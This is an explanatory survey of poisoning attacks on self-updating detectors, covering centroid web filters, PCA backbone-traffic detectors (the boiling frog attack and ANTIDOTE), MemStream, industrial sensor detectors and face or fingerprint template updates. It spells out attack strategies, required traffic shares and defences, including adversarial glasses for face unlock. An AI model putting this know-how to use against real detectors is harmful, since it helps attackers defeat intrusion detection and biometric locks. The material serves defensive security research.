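To see what the cap means for web traffic, Kloft and Laskov converted the distances they had measured for the 20 classes of exploit into critical shares, using D/(1 + D). These shares range from 5.5%, for an exploit against the mail-administration program ALT-N WebAdmin, to 15.2%, for one against the WebDAV file-editing function of Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. Fifteen of the 20 lie between 13.2% and 15.2%. The journal text gives the range as 5–20%, while their shorter paper gives 5–15%, which fits the figures better.

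These shares come from the formula. Kloft and Laskov ran full attacks only for the nearest and the farthest exploit, against average-out and for ten windows' worth of arrivals. The WebDAV attack failed at ν = 0.14 and succeeded at ν = 0.16, on either side of the predicted 0.152. The WebAdmin attack succeeded at 0.06 and failed at 0.045. (The journal text says 0.45, but its graph shows that this is a misprint.)

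The paper calls the bounds "surprisingly tight". These tests are consistent with the bounds but could not have detected a small error in them. The paper presents the predicted 15.2% as the value for α up to 0.005, but that figure ignores false alarms. With α = 0.005, the fuller formula gives lower predictions, 14.8% for WebDAV and 5.0% for WebAdmin, which fit the same four runs equally well.

How hard it is to supply such a share depends on the site. At the institute, an attacker would need to add between 840 and 2,600 requests a day, or at most one every 33 seconds. On a site with a million genuine requests a day, the attacker would need to add 58,000 to 179,000. Kloft and Laskov argue that the attack could require excessive resources on highly visible sites, which is plausible if the attacker has to maintain this share for a long time.

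An attacker may not need a large share of all the traffic, because he can choose when to send his requests, whereas the coin-toss model spreads them evenly through the stream. A site with a million requests a day receives about 12 a second. If its filter uses average-out with n = 1,000 and updates after every request, an attacker who sends 190 requests within one second moves the average by almost 0.19 radii. That is enough for every exploit in the test, yet it is only 0.02% of the day's traffic. His progress depends on his share of the requests over roughly the time the working set takes to turn over. Holding back a day's data and shuffling it before training would remove the advantage of a burst, since each carefully placed request would then arrive out of order among thousands of genuine ones.

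### A learner that keeps everything has the same cap

Kloft and Laskov call the cap a "much stronger security guarantee" than the exponential bound for a learner that never discards data. However, the exponential bound assumes an attacker who supplies every request, so the windowed learner faces a weaker attacker in this comparison. Kloft and Laskov do not compare the two learners when the attacker supplies the same share of requests to each, so the figures below are new calculations from their model.

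For the keep-everything learner, the push and the pull per arrival are the same as before, but the divisor grows from n to n + i. The average therefore stops moving at the same point, ν/(1 − ν), and only takes longer to get there. To a close approximation,

E(D) = ν/(1 − ν) × [1 − (n/(n + i))^(1 − ν)]

For oldest-out, the full-control calculation carries over, except that each arrival during the first window now adds only ν(D + 1)/n on average, so that D = e^(νi/n) − 1. For ν = 0.15 and n = 1,000, the expected displacements are:

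| Learner | D after 1,000 arrivals | D after 10,000 arrivals | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-everything | 0.079 | 0.153 | 0.176 |
| Average-out | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| Oldest-out | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

Discarding old data therefore brings the attacker to the limit sooner but does not raise it. With a share of 16%, just above the critical value, the WebDAV exploit would get through after about 1,220 arrivals under oldest-out (under two hours on the institute's server), 3,340 under average-out (about five hours) and 27,300 under keep-everything (38 hours).

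The difference grows as the keep-everything learner gets older. The burst of 190 requests works because the working set holds only 1,000. After one day on the same busy site, a keep-everything learner would hold about a million requests, and an attacker would need roughly 196,000 in a row to cover the same 0.179 radii. Against an average-out learner with n = 1,000,000, the attacker would need about 179,000. At such short distances, the filter's protection comes from the number of requests the learner holds, and it makes little difference whether the learner eventually discards any.

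All these figures assume that genuine traffic stays centred where it was, although the reason for discarding data is that traffic changes. Any drift of normal requests towards the exploit adds to the attacker's displacement. If they drift away from it, the filter lags behind and rejects more of them, which weakens their pull on the detector's centre.

### One-shot training and a fixed acceptance test

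Neither of these learners matches one-shot training, because in both the acceptance test moves with the poisoned average. Suppose instead that the defender checks the whole dataset against a trusted sample and then fits the model once. The test then stays fixed at the clean starting point for every training example.

The attacker can now place his points no further than one radius from the original centre, however many he has already sent. If they make up a fraction ν of the data and the genuine points average out to the original centre, then the average of the whole set lies at

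D = ν

A learner that updates continually but keeps a fixed test can approach this value but cannot exceed it in expectation. The table compares this value with the cap for a moving test.

| Attacker's share ν | Highest expected D, fixed test | Highest expected D, moving test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.176 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |

The two tests differ little when the attacker's share is small. With a fixed test, the critical share would rise from 15.2% to 17.9% for the WebDAV exploit and from 5.5% to 5.8% for WebAdmin. The difference is much larger at higher shares. No attacker can move the average by more than one radius if the test is fixed, even by supplying all the data, whereas the limit for a moving test grows without bound as ν approaches one. The last two figures in the right-hand column are too low in practice, because they assume that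 the filter accepts all genuine requests, and at a displacement of nine radii it would accept none.

Consider an exploit that needs a displacement of D = 3, in the simple model where the filter accepts all genuine traffic, with ν = 0.9 and n = 1,000. Average-out reaches this displacement after about 4,050 arrivals and keep-everything after about 56,700, but a learner with a fixed test never reaches it. The moving test therefore makes the displacement possible, and the window determines how long it takes.

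Periodic retraining lies between these cases. Suppose the defender screens a batch of data with the current model, fits a new model to that batch alone and then screens the next batch with the new model. The first round moves the average by ν, as in one-shot training. In the second round the attacker's points can lie at ν + 1, so the new average is ν(ν + 1), or ν + ν². Further rounds give

ν + ν² + ν³ + … = ν/(1 − ν)

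The first term is the damage that one-shot training allows, and all the later terms come from using a poisoned model to screen the next model's training data. For ν = 0.15 the displacement is 0.150 after one round, 0.1725 after two and 0.1759 after three. Retraining less often therefore helps little against an attacker with a small share, because most of the damage occurs in the first round.

The advantage of one-shot training depends on having clean data to screen against. Without screening, the attacker could put copies of the exploit into the dataset, and a single point L radii away would move the mean of N points by L/N radii. Kloft and Laskov discuss a screening method by Cretu and colleagues that does not need a fully trusted sample. It trains many small models on different parts of the data and removes requests that some of those models flag as abnormal. This could filter out small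 amounts of attack traffic that entered the training data by accident. A later version uses earlier small models to screen the data for the newest one. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the earlier models can craft requests that all of them accept, and so poison the next model.

The drawback of a fixed test is that the filter can't learn from normal traffic that has moved outside the original region. Someone has to reset the test when the site changes, and resetting it to the filter's current average starts the next round of the series.

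### After the attack stops

Discarding old data has one clear advantage for the defender, which is that the poison leaves too. Kloft and Laskov analyse only the attack itself, but their update rules also determine how quickly the average returns. Suppose an attacker with a 15% share stops after 10,000 arrivals, and from then on the filter receives and accepts only genuine requests. With n = 1,000 at the start, the recovery times are:

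| Learner | D when the attack stops | Genuine requests until D halves | Genuine requests until 1% of it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest-out | 0.176 | 500 | 990 |
| Average-out | 0.176 | 693 | about 4,600 |
| Keep-everything | 0.153 | 11,000 | about 1,089,000 |

At the institute, the poison would be gone after about 100 minutes under oldest-out, and down to 1% in less than eight hours under average-out. The keep-everything learner can only dilute the poison with new data. It already holds 11,000 requests, so to reach 1% it would need 99 times as many new ones, which would take about 75 days to arrive.

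The attacker therefore has less time to use what he has gained from a windowed filter. With a 16% share he can bring the average to 0.190 radii, which is more than the 0.179 the WebDAV exploit needs. If he then stops, the filter rejects the exploit again after about 60 genuine requests under either oldest-out or average-out. At the institute's traffic rate, he would have about six minutes to send the exploit.

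All of this requires the filter to accept genuine requests, which it stops doing after a severe attack. If the average has moved more than two radii, every request the filter used to accept now lies outside the accepted region. The filter rejects all normal traffic and learns from none of it, so the average stays where the attacker left it, whatever the replacement rule. In the byte-length example, this happens once the average exceeds 535 bytes, well before the 609-byte exploit gets through.

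The operator would quickly notice that the filter was blocking everyone, and would then need a clean state to restore. If an oldest-out learner has replaced its whole window since the attack began, it holds no earlier requests, so the operator must have saved a copy elsewhere. If he can identify the poisoned requests, he can delete them from a learner that stores its examples and recalculate the average. He can't do this with average-out, which stores only the average. A model trained once doesn't recover by itself either, and stays poisoned until someone refits it, which the operator can do with a cleaned dataset if he kept the original.

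## Network and industrial detectors retrained on recent traffic

Unlike the web filter, which updates after every request, many other detectors collect data for a fixed period and then refit the model from scratch on that period alone. This is a sliding window that moves in blocks, with each period's data replacing the whole previous working set. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector of this kind that monitors a backbone network, the long-distance links that carry traffic between cities.

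### How the weekly detector works

The operator of a backbone network wants to notice sudden surges in traffic between two cities, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. Each link carries many of these flows, and the operator can usually measure only their total easily. Rubinstein and colleagues used six months of 2004 data from Abilene, a backbone that connected American universities. It had 12 nodes and therefore 144 possible flows, including traffic that enters and leaves at the same node. The detector uses the totals for 54 links, measured every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week.

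Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed the detector in 2004. They had noticed that normal link volumes rise and fall together, so most of the variation in the 54 numbers lies along a few directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible at right angles to those before it. For Abilene, four components capture most of the variation. The detector subtracts the average c from a measurement x and splits the rest into a part that lies within these four directions and a residual. It raises an alarm if

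‖P(x − c)‖² > Q

where P keeps only the residual and Q is a threshold calculated from the training data.

A flood of size δ along one flow adds δ to every link on its route. If the route's direction in the 54-dimensional space makes an angle φ with the normal directions, the flood changes the residual in proportion to δ·sin φ. The residual contains the whole flood at 90 degrees, half of it at 30 degrees, and about a sixth at 10 degrees. The attacker therefore tries to turn the normal directions towards the route he plans to flood.

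Retraining gives the attacker an opportunity to poison the detector. Each week's detector is trained on the previous week's measurements, excluding those that the previous detector flagged as anomalous. As with the web filter, each model therefore filters the training data for the next.

Here, however, the attacker can't add examples, because the detector records them at fixed intervals, 2,016 a week. Instead, he adds traffic to the network, which raises some of the numbers in each new example. His strength is therefore the percentage by which he increases average traffic on the target route, and the share ν has no direct equivalent. The fixed intervals also prevent him from replacing old examples faster by sending a burst of traffic.

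### How added traffic turns the principal direction

Rubinstein and colleagues call the added traffic chaff. The attacker sends it along the target route from a node where he controls some customers' machines or a router. PCA finds the directions in which traffic varies most, so the chaff has to make the traffic on the route more variable. A constant stream would have little effect because the detector subtracts the average.

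Chaff adds the most variance when the route is already busy, because variance depends on squared deviations. Suppose traffic on the route is 20 units above its average. Ten units of chaff raise the squared deviation from 400 to 900, a gain of 500. The same ten units add only 100 when traffic is at its average, and when it is 20 units below, they reduce the squared deviation from 400 to 100. (These figures leave out the small change in the average.)

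Their main attack, Add-More-If-Bigger, does this. At each moment the attacker sends

chaff = (max{0, y − α})^θ

where y is the current traffic on the link where his chaff enters, α is usually the mean of that traffic, and θ sets the strength. He needs to know only the traffic on that one link. Rubinstein and colleagues compared this attacker with an uninformed one, who sends fixed amounts of chaff at random times, and with a globally informed one, who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. They consider such knowledge unrealistic but use the globally informed attacker to find out how far the method could go. Under simplifying assumptions, even he does best by sending chaff only along the target route. Poisoning a larger flow that dominates the principal components would gain him less.

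### Poisoning within one week

For the one-week attack, the researchers added chaff to week 20 of the Abilene data and trained the detector on that week. They then simulated a flood on each of the 144 flows in each of the 2,016 intervals of week 21 and counted how many the detector missed. They chose these weeks because the clean detector missed the fewest floods in them.

The clean detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When the locally informed attacker raised average traffic on the route by 10%, the detector missed 28%, and the same increase by the globally informed attacker raised the miss rate to 38%. The globally informed attacker could push it above 90% with about 30% more traffic, but Rubinstein and colleagues warn that an operator would probably notice so much chaff. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) had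 earlier reported a slightly lower miss rate, 24%, for the locally informed attack at a 10% increase. It also found that using more principal components did not help the defender.

Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The 2009 experiments measured the share of floods detected and the share of normal intervals that raised an alarm across the full range of thresholds. With 10% chaff, the trade-off between the two was much worse than on clean data, and with 20% the detector performed close to random guessing.

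All these averages assume that the flood is the same size in every flow. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but kept the test so they could compare their results with earlier work. The comparison between clean and poisoned detectors is more reliable than the absolute miss rates.

### The boiling frog attack

The one-week attack would also work against a detector trained only once, if the attacker could poison its single training week. Repeated retraining lets him spread the poisoning over several weeks. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call the boiling frog attack, he starts with a little chaff and sends more each week, so each new detector learns from slightly more distorted traffic than the one before. In the final week he stops sending chaff and launches the flood.

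The tests used weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% in the average traffic on the attacked links. At 5%, the detector missed half of the floods after three weeks, and at 15% it missed more than 70%. Slower growth also raised the miss rate substantially but took many more weeks.

| Attack | Extra traffic in the last poisoned week | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.67% |
| One week, locally informed | 10% | 28% |
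| One week, globally informed | 10% | 38% |
| Three weeks, 5% growth a week | about 16% | 50% |
| Three weeks, 15% growth a week | about 52% | over 70% |

The figures of 16% and 52% come from compounding the growth rates over three weeks, since 1.05³ is about 1.16 and 1.15³ is about 1.52. A one-week attack needs to increase traffic by roughly 18% to make the detector miss half of the floods. The three-week attack avoids a sudden jump, but it ends with almost as much chaff and sends more in total, about 31% of one normal week's traffic on those links.

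This is also why the chaff passes the detector's own filter. In the third week at 5% growth, the links carry about 16% more traffic than before the attack, but only 5% more than in the week used to train the current detector. The normal directions have turned part of the way towards the target route, so most of the chaff lies within them and adds little to the residual. As in the web filter's batch-by-batch retraining, traffic from before the attack is no longer used in training.

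The rejection rates support this explanation. Under the three slower schedules, the detector discarded about 5% of the chaff every week. At 15% growth it initially discarded much more, but after about a month the rate fell to the level of the slower schedules, because enough chaff had got through to change the model. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that growth of 2–5% a week suits an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed.

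They ran the multi-week attack on synthetic traffic because the real traffic changed too much from week to week for the clean detector to work consistently. They fitted a model of daily and weekly cycles, random noise and occasional anomalies to week 20, then generated further weeks with the same pattern. They argue that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. This is a reasonable criticism of the detector, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how quickly the attack would progress on a real network, where ordinary changes could hide the chaff or overwhelm its effect.

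Weekly replacement also limits how long the attacker can wait. A model trained on poisoned data stays in use for the next week, so he has seven days to launch the flood. If he sends no chaff during that week, the next detector learns from traffic without it.

### A robust version of PCA

The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, keeps the weekly schedule and the filter but changes how the detector measures spread. Ordinary PCA uses the standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. The robust version uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the points' distances from the median of the data. Multiplying the MAD by about 1.48 makes it comparable with a standard deviation for bell-shaped data.

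For the volumes 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is about 1.6 and the scaled median absolute deviation (MAD) is about 1.5. If an attacker raises the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 40, but the MAD doesn't change, because the median is still 10 and the median distance from it is still 1.

An existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, searches for the directions in which this robust spread is largest. No efficient exact method is known, so the algorithm tries a grid of angles, keeps the best direction and searches more finely around it. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a kind of median instead of the mean. It replaces the alarm threshold too, because the old formula assumed bell-shaped residuals and would have flagged far too much normal traffic under PCA-GRID. The new threshold uses the median and MAD of the residuals and assumes a distribution with heavier tails.

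In his dissertation, Nelson, a co-author of the 2009 paper, reports that ANTIDOTE performed about as well as the original detector on clean data, with a loss of accuracy he calls insignificant. With 10% chaff from the locally informed attacker, the original detector's tradeoff between detections and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly. ANTIDOTE did better on nearly all the flows. It also rejected more of the contaminated training data, which matters for the boiling frog attack because each week's rejections determine how far the next model can turn. However, finding the principal directions takes more work with ANTIDOTE.

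He also found that some flows were vulnerable before any poisoning. Over 24 weeks of real traffic, the original detector consistently left little residual for the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, so an attacker could have hidden a flood there without much preparation. PCA-GRID removed that weakness, but both methods remained moderately vulnerable on traffic that both entered and left the network at Washington.

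The MAD has a breakdown point of 50%, so an attacker must corrupt half of the data to push the estimate arbitrarily far, but corrupting less may still shift it by a smaller amount. Add-More-If-Bigger also adds some chaff to every interval in which traffic exceeds its mean, which could be close to half of the intervals. The evidence for ANTIDOTE is therefore mainly experimental.

### MemStream and its memory of accepted records

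*MemStream* (Bhatia and colleagues, 2021) describes a later detector that updates record by record. A neural network turns each record into a short list of features, and a memory holds N recent lists. A new record gets a high anomaly score if its feature list is far from its K nearest neighbours in the memory. If the score is below a threshold β, the new list replaces the oldest one. As in the web filter, the model uses its own score as the acceptance test.

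The researchers compared this rule with others on KDDCUP99, an old benchmark of simulated network connections. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal record.

| Memory policy | AUC |
|---|---|
| No updates | 0.938 |
| Discard the least recently used entry | 0.946 |
| Discard a random entry | 0.946 |
| Discard the oldest entry | 0.980 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the result to oldest-out keeping the memory close to the current trend. In the centroid detector, the same property let an attacker who supplied all the data progress fastest. The table reports accuracy on ordinary traffic, so it does not show which policy would best resist poisoning. A strict threshold is not an easy remedy either, because lowering β to 0.1 or below reduced the AUC to 0.938, the same as with no updates. This suggests that almost nothing new entered the memory.

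*Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2023), a thesis that includes MemStream, credits the system with a "self-correcting and recovering mechanism" against memory poisoning. The mechanism scores each record by its distances to its K nearest stored entries, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, starting from the nearest. Suppose K = 3 and one anomalous entry has entered the memory by mistake, with all the normal entries at a distance L from it. If γ = 0, only the nearest entry counts, so another copy of the anomaly scores zero and enters the memory. With γ = 0.5 the weighted average distance is 0.43L, and with γ = 1 it is 0.67L. If that distance still exceeds the threshold β, the detector rejects further copies, and the bad entry leaves once N newer records have replaced the memory's contents.

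Bhatia and colleagues tested this by placing one anomalous element in the memory and trying different values of γ on NSL-KDD, a revised version of the same benchmark. This tests recovery from an isolated mistake but not resistance to an adaptive attacker, who could plant three entries close together, after which γ no longer makes any difference.

Such an attacker could also move in small steps. Suppose an idealised memory uses the weighted average above as its score, and he can place records anywhere along a line leading away from normal traffic. Once he has a chain of records spaced v apart, his next one lies at distances v, 2v and 3v from the last three. With γ = 1 its score is 2v, so he can advance by almost β/2 each time. With γ = 0 he could advance by almost β, so using three neighbours halves his speed but does not stop him.

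Unlike with a centroid, genuine records do not pull the chain back, because the score depends only on nearby entries. They only push out the attacker's older entries. To keep three entries in a memory of 256, the size that worked best in one of the MemStream experiments, the attacker must supply at least three of every 256 accepted records, or about 1.2%. These figures come from a calculation, and real records would be harder to place, but they show that the cap of ν/(1 − ν) applies to detectors based on an average and does not automatically protect those that score records by nearby entries in memory.

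Filtering out suspicious records can harm a detector even without an attacker. *FITNESS* (Sankararaman, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) argues that a detector such as MemStream can mistake an abrupt change in normal data for a series of anomalies and so reject the records it needs to learn from. The paper proves a result of this kind for a simpler detector that stores every record it classifies as normal and never discards any. After certain sudden changes, this detector's total error grows in proportion to the length of the stream, even with no corrupted data.

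A plain sliding window of B points avoids that problem, but choosing B involves a tradeoff. Random error shrinks as 1/√B, while the error from outdated or corrupted points can grow in proportion to B, since each such point stays for B steps. The best window size therefore depends on how fast the data change and how many points are corrupt, which the operator usually doesn't know. FITNESS adjusts the window automatically, estimating the average from the largest set of recent points that still look relevant.

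Its guarantee covers streams in which corrupted points make up a shrinking fraction of the total, so it does not cover an attacker who corrupts a constant share ν. The same paper shows that, for bell-shaped data with a fixed centre, any algorithm's total error over T arrivals can then reach at least a constant times ν(1 − ν)T. A better replacement rule may reduce the constant, but the average error per arrival does not shrink to zero.

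### Industrial control systems

Sensors in a water plant or factory measure quantities such as tank levels and flow rates, and detectors look for combinations of readings that suggest an attack. Equipment wears and operating conditions change, so operators may retrain these detectors on recent readings. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai studied an attacker who controls a sensor and sends false readings during normal operation, so that the retrained detector later overlooks an attack on the plant. They attacked neural-network detectors, including autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct normal signals and raise an alarm when the reconstruction error is large.

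Kravchik and colleagues built the poison in two ways and demonstrated both on synthetic signals and on data from a real control system. The first method interpolates between a normal signal and the false signal that the attacker eventually wants to use. The intermediate signals have to stay close enough to normal for the current detector to accept them, and retraining on them leads it to accept more extreme ones. This applies the boiling frog idea to the shape of a signal instead of the volume of traffic. The second method, back-gradient optimisation, traces the training process backwards to calculate how a small change in the poison would alter the trained detector, then adjusts the poison accordingly.

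An attacker who controls a sensor supplies all of its readings, so no genuine readings from that sensor offset the false ones. The other sensors still limit what the attacker can plausibly report. If the tank level appears to rise while the flow meters show no water coming in, the readings look inconsistent. The control system may also respond to a false reading, for example by closing a valve, and so change the signals the attacker was relying on.

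One possible defence is to retrain on a mixture of recent data and an archive recorded before any attack. The centroid model shows what this could achieve. Suppose a fraction m of every training set comes from the archive, and the attacker supplies all the rest. If the current average lies D radii from the original centre, his new points can lie at D + 1, so retraining moves the average to (1 − m)(D + 1). Repeated rounds bring it to

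D = (1 − m)/m

The attacker can move the average by at most one radius when half the data comes from the archive, and by at most four radii when a fifth does. He can move it any distance if none of the data comes from the archive.

The archive limits how far the detector can follow genuine change as much as it limits the attacker. At the attacker's limit, the accepted region reaches 1/m radii from the original centre. If normal data drift slowly to a distance of s radii, the average moves only (1 − m)s and lags behind by m·s. The detector starts to reject typical normal data once that lag exceeds one radius, which happens when s exceeds 1/m. With a half-and-half mixture, the limit is two radii for both the attacker and the plant's own drift. To follow the plant further, the operator has to update the archive, and someone has to check that the new data are clean.

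### Malware detectors that watch for drift

Malware classifiers also become less accurate as new malicious programs appear. Some systems add a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike the classifier's training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) investigate evasion and poisoning attacks against these detectors, and note that it was unclear how such attacks affect a drift detector and a classifier working together. The two models have different purposes and use different techniques, so the drift detector may still flag a file that evades the classifier. But if analysts label the flagged files and retrain the classifier on them, the drift detector also affects which files the classifier learns from. An attacker who can keep certain files from being flagged could then keep them out of the training data.

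## Face and fingerprint systems that update their own templates

A phone with face unlock compares each new image with a template, the reference data it stored when the owner enrolled. A face's appearance changes with age, beards, glasses and lighting, and a few enrolment images can't cover all of these, so many systems update their own templates. If a login matches closely enough, the system treats the image as the owner's and adds it to the template. As in the web filter, the current model determines which data the next model learns from.

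Self-updating face and fingerprint systems often keep only five or ten samples per person. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (2019) lists storage space and computation among the critical constraints on such systems, and proposes a way to keep a limited set of templates representative over time. A doctoral thesis by Orru warns that adaptive systems tend to keep growing and may store impostors' samples. An attacker can deliberately get his samples stored by wearing a disguise until the template has moved far enough for the system to accept his undisguised face.

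### Poisoning an average face

In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues applied Kloft and Laskov's analysis to faces in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*. Their system uses PCA to turn the thousands of pixel values in an image into a point in a space with far fewer dimensions. A user's template is the average of his n enrolment images in this reduced space. The system scores a new image by its distance from that average:

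score = 1/(1 + distance)

An image has to reach one threshold to log in and a higher one, θ, to update the template. It therefore updates the template only if its distance from the average is at most

r = 1/θ − 1

The best fake face lies on the edge of this update region, in the direction of the attacker's own average face, as Kloft and Laskov's argument implies. PCA also makes this face easy to produce, because a point in the reduced space converts back into a picture, which the attacker prints and holds up to the camera. The first fakes look like the victim, and later ones look more and more like the attacker.

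The experiment used 60 webcam images of each of 40 people, taken in two sessions about two weeks apart. Ten images formed each person's template. Every person attacked every other, which made 1,560 pairs, and the victim never logged in during an attack. Under average-out, most attackers needed 10 to 20 fakes to replace the victim's average face completely with their own. With n = 10, this means that the two averages were about one to two radii apart. For a keep-everything learner, the sum from the centroid analysis gives 19 fakes for one radius and 68 for two. Biggio and colleagues also found much higher numbers under that rule. (Their printed bounds divide the distance by θ instead of r, apparently by mistake.)

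An attacker can stop long before the replacement is complete. Under average-out, the chance that the system accepted the attacker's face rose from about 1% to 10–20% after five fakes, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. The victim's acceptance rate hardly changed after five fakes but fell considerably after ten, when the system accepted the attacker much more often than the victim. The keep-everything rule reduced the attacker's gains but did not prevent them. The two rules differ little over so few steps, since five fakes move the average by 0.39 radii under keep-everything and 0.5 under average-out. Halving the enrolment set to five images halved the number of fakes needed under both rules.

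The tested system was not very useful. Its update threshold was so strict that, for most users, no genuine image in the test changed the template, so they were exposed to poisoning without benefiting from self-update. The system also rejected several users more than half the time. A looser threshold would let the template follow the real user, but each fake could then move it further.

### Several templates, and users locked out

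*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per person, to other matching methods and to attackers with less information. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) gives an example of a less informed attacker, who doesn't know his victim's template but has found a photograph, perhaps on a social network, that is similar enough to pass the update test. He starts from this photograph instead of the stored average.

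The template in this example is the average of the latest five accepted images, so each newly accepted image replaces the oldest. The less informed attacker uses 14 fakes, more than an attacker who knows the template needs. Both attackers already have a high chance of getting in after submitting half of their fakes.

With a window of five, the first five accepted fakes remove every genuine image. The real user soon notices being rejected. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) reports that in the 2013 experiments with five enrolment samples, the system rejected the victim more than 40% of the time after five injected samples and more than 90% after ten. Roli and colleagues call this a side effect and suggest that keeping several templates per user can reduce it, presumably because the victim can still match the remaining genuine templates. That depends on the replacement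 rule, because always replacing the oldest template would eventually remove all the genuine ones.

Other attackers want to lock the user out. In *LOPA*, Xue, He and colleagues (2020) attacked a fingerprint system that compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork. They applied small linear transformations to the minutiae in the victim's template and submitted the altered prints as logins, each of which shifted the template a little further. The average acceptance rate of the genuine fingers fell by 42.86%. This attack starts from the victim's own fingerprint data, which is harder to obtain than a photograph of a face. But the attacker can shift the template in any direction, as long as it ends up far enough from the real finger.

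### An attacker with one photograph

Lovisotto and colleagues designed their attack to leave the victim's access intact, because a user who can't log in will probably enrol again, which erases the poison. They also objected to the assumption that the attacker can present arbitrary fake images. If a printed face gets past the system's liveness check, which tries to tell a real face from a picture, the attacker can log in by holding up a photograph of the victim. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025), in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, study how to plant a backdoor in such checks by poisoning their training data. An attacker who managed this would have less need to poison the template.

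In *Biometric Backdoors*, the attacker instead shows the camera his own face, wearing glasses with specially coloured frames. He has one photograph of the victim that the system would accept. He can't feed image files into the device, read the template or see exactly where the acceptance boundary lies. In the main, white-box version of the attack, he has a copy of the system's neural network. He also has to limit failed attempts, since a phone may ask for a PIN after a few of them.

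The network converts a face image into a list of numbers, 512 for FaceNet, which act as coordinates that place images of the same person close together. The attacker searches for frame colours in two stages. He first finds a pattern that leaves the position of his own face unchanged. He then gradually changes the colours to move that position towards the victim's photograph, and saves the patterns along the way. The search favours printable colours and smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels. It also uses many images of the attacker at once, so that a pattern still works if his pose changes slightly.

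The attacker has to choose a pattern just close enough to the victim to pass, because a sample near the acceptance boundary moves the template further. To estimate where that boundary lies, he rehearses the attack on other people whose images he has. Lovisotto and colleagues based the estimate on only ten pairs of people, and the system accepted more than 79% of the samples chosen this way. If the system rejects a sample, the attacker tries a pattern closer to the victim.

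The experiments used 1,000 attacker–victim pairs from a public collection of face images, with three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) and three ways of comparing a new image with the stored ones. The centroid classifier measures the new image's distance from the average of the stored images, and the maximum classifier measures its distance from the closest one. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the stored images. Each victim enrolled with ten images, and the system kept every image it later accepted. An attack succeeded if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's images without glasses. The table gives the range of success rates across the three networks, with failed attempts included in the count.

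| Classifier | Weight of stored samples | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Centroid | recent samples count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Maximum | equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Maximum | recent samples count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| SVM | equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| SVM | recent samples count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

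Every combination gave the attacker a success rate above 70% within ten attempts. The system rejected real users hardly more often than before, largely because it still held their enrolment samples. Keeping all samples slows this attack but also makes it harder to notice, because real users see few extra rejections.

In the black-box version, the attacker designs the glasses with a different network from the one the system uses. The success rate after ten attempts fell to around 15%, ranging from 5% to 30% depending on the networks and the classifier. In 85% of the pairs, the search never produced a pattern that the system accepted. Another 2% failed because the template had moved too little after ten injections. The main obstacle was therefore getting a first sample accepted, and after that the template usually moved far enough. Even this attacker could rehearse on the target system, which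 helped him estimate which samples it would accept.

Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses to photographs digitally and did not test printed ones in front of a camera. Earlier work had shown that people can fool face recognition with real printed glasses, but poisoning requires more precision because a sample has to fall within a narrow range of distances from the template. The study only modeled the physical limits, so its success rates could be higher than an attacker would achieve with a real camera.

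### Why keeping every sample gives little protection

The exponential bound for a keep-everything learner is proportional to the size of the initial set, so it gives little protection when that set is small. If a set began with ten enrolment samples, ten accepted injections make up half of it and can move its average by up to 0.67 radii. If the owner's logins have already increased the set to 500, the same ten injections make up 2% and move the average by at most 0.02 radii. A centroid template therefore becomes safer with use and is most vulnerable soon after enrolment. Both Biggio's and Lovisotto's experiments start at that point and include no genuine logins during the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues leave the longer-term comparison of update rules to future work.

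The maximum classifier doesn't become safer in this way. As with MemStream, genuine samples elsewhere in the memory don't outweigh one that resembles the attacker. Never discarding data is a disadvantage here because the attacker's sample stays permanently. If the system kept only 50 samples and replaced the oldest first, 50 later logins by the owner would remove it. But the attacker could renew it by logging in, since the system would store his own face each time.

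Giving recent samples more weight brings back much of the effect of a short window, even though the system still stores everything. Lovisotto and colleagues weight each sample by

w = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where x runs from −5 for the oldest sample to 5 for the newest. If the samples are evenly spaced on this scale, a single injection into a ten-sample template carries 18% of the total weight instead of 9%. Three injections carry 45% instead of 23%, and ten carry 87% instead of 50%. This explains why the success rate against the centroid classifier after three attempts rose from 9–20% to 55–86%. The SVM doesn't fit the pattern as well. Recency weighting helped the attacker at first, but lowered his success rate after ten attempts, and the paper does not explain why.

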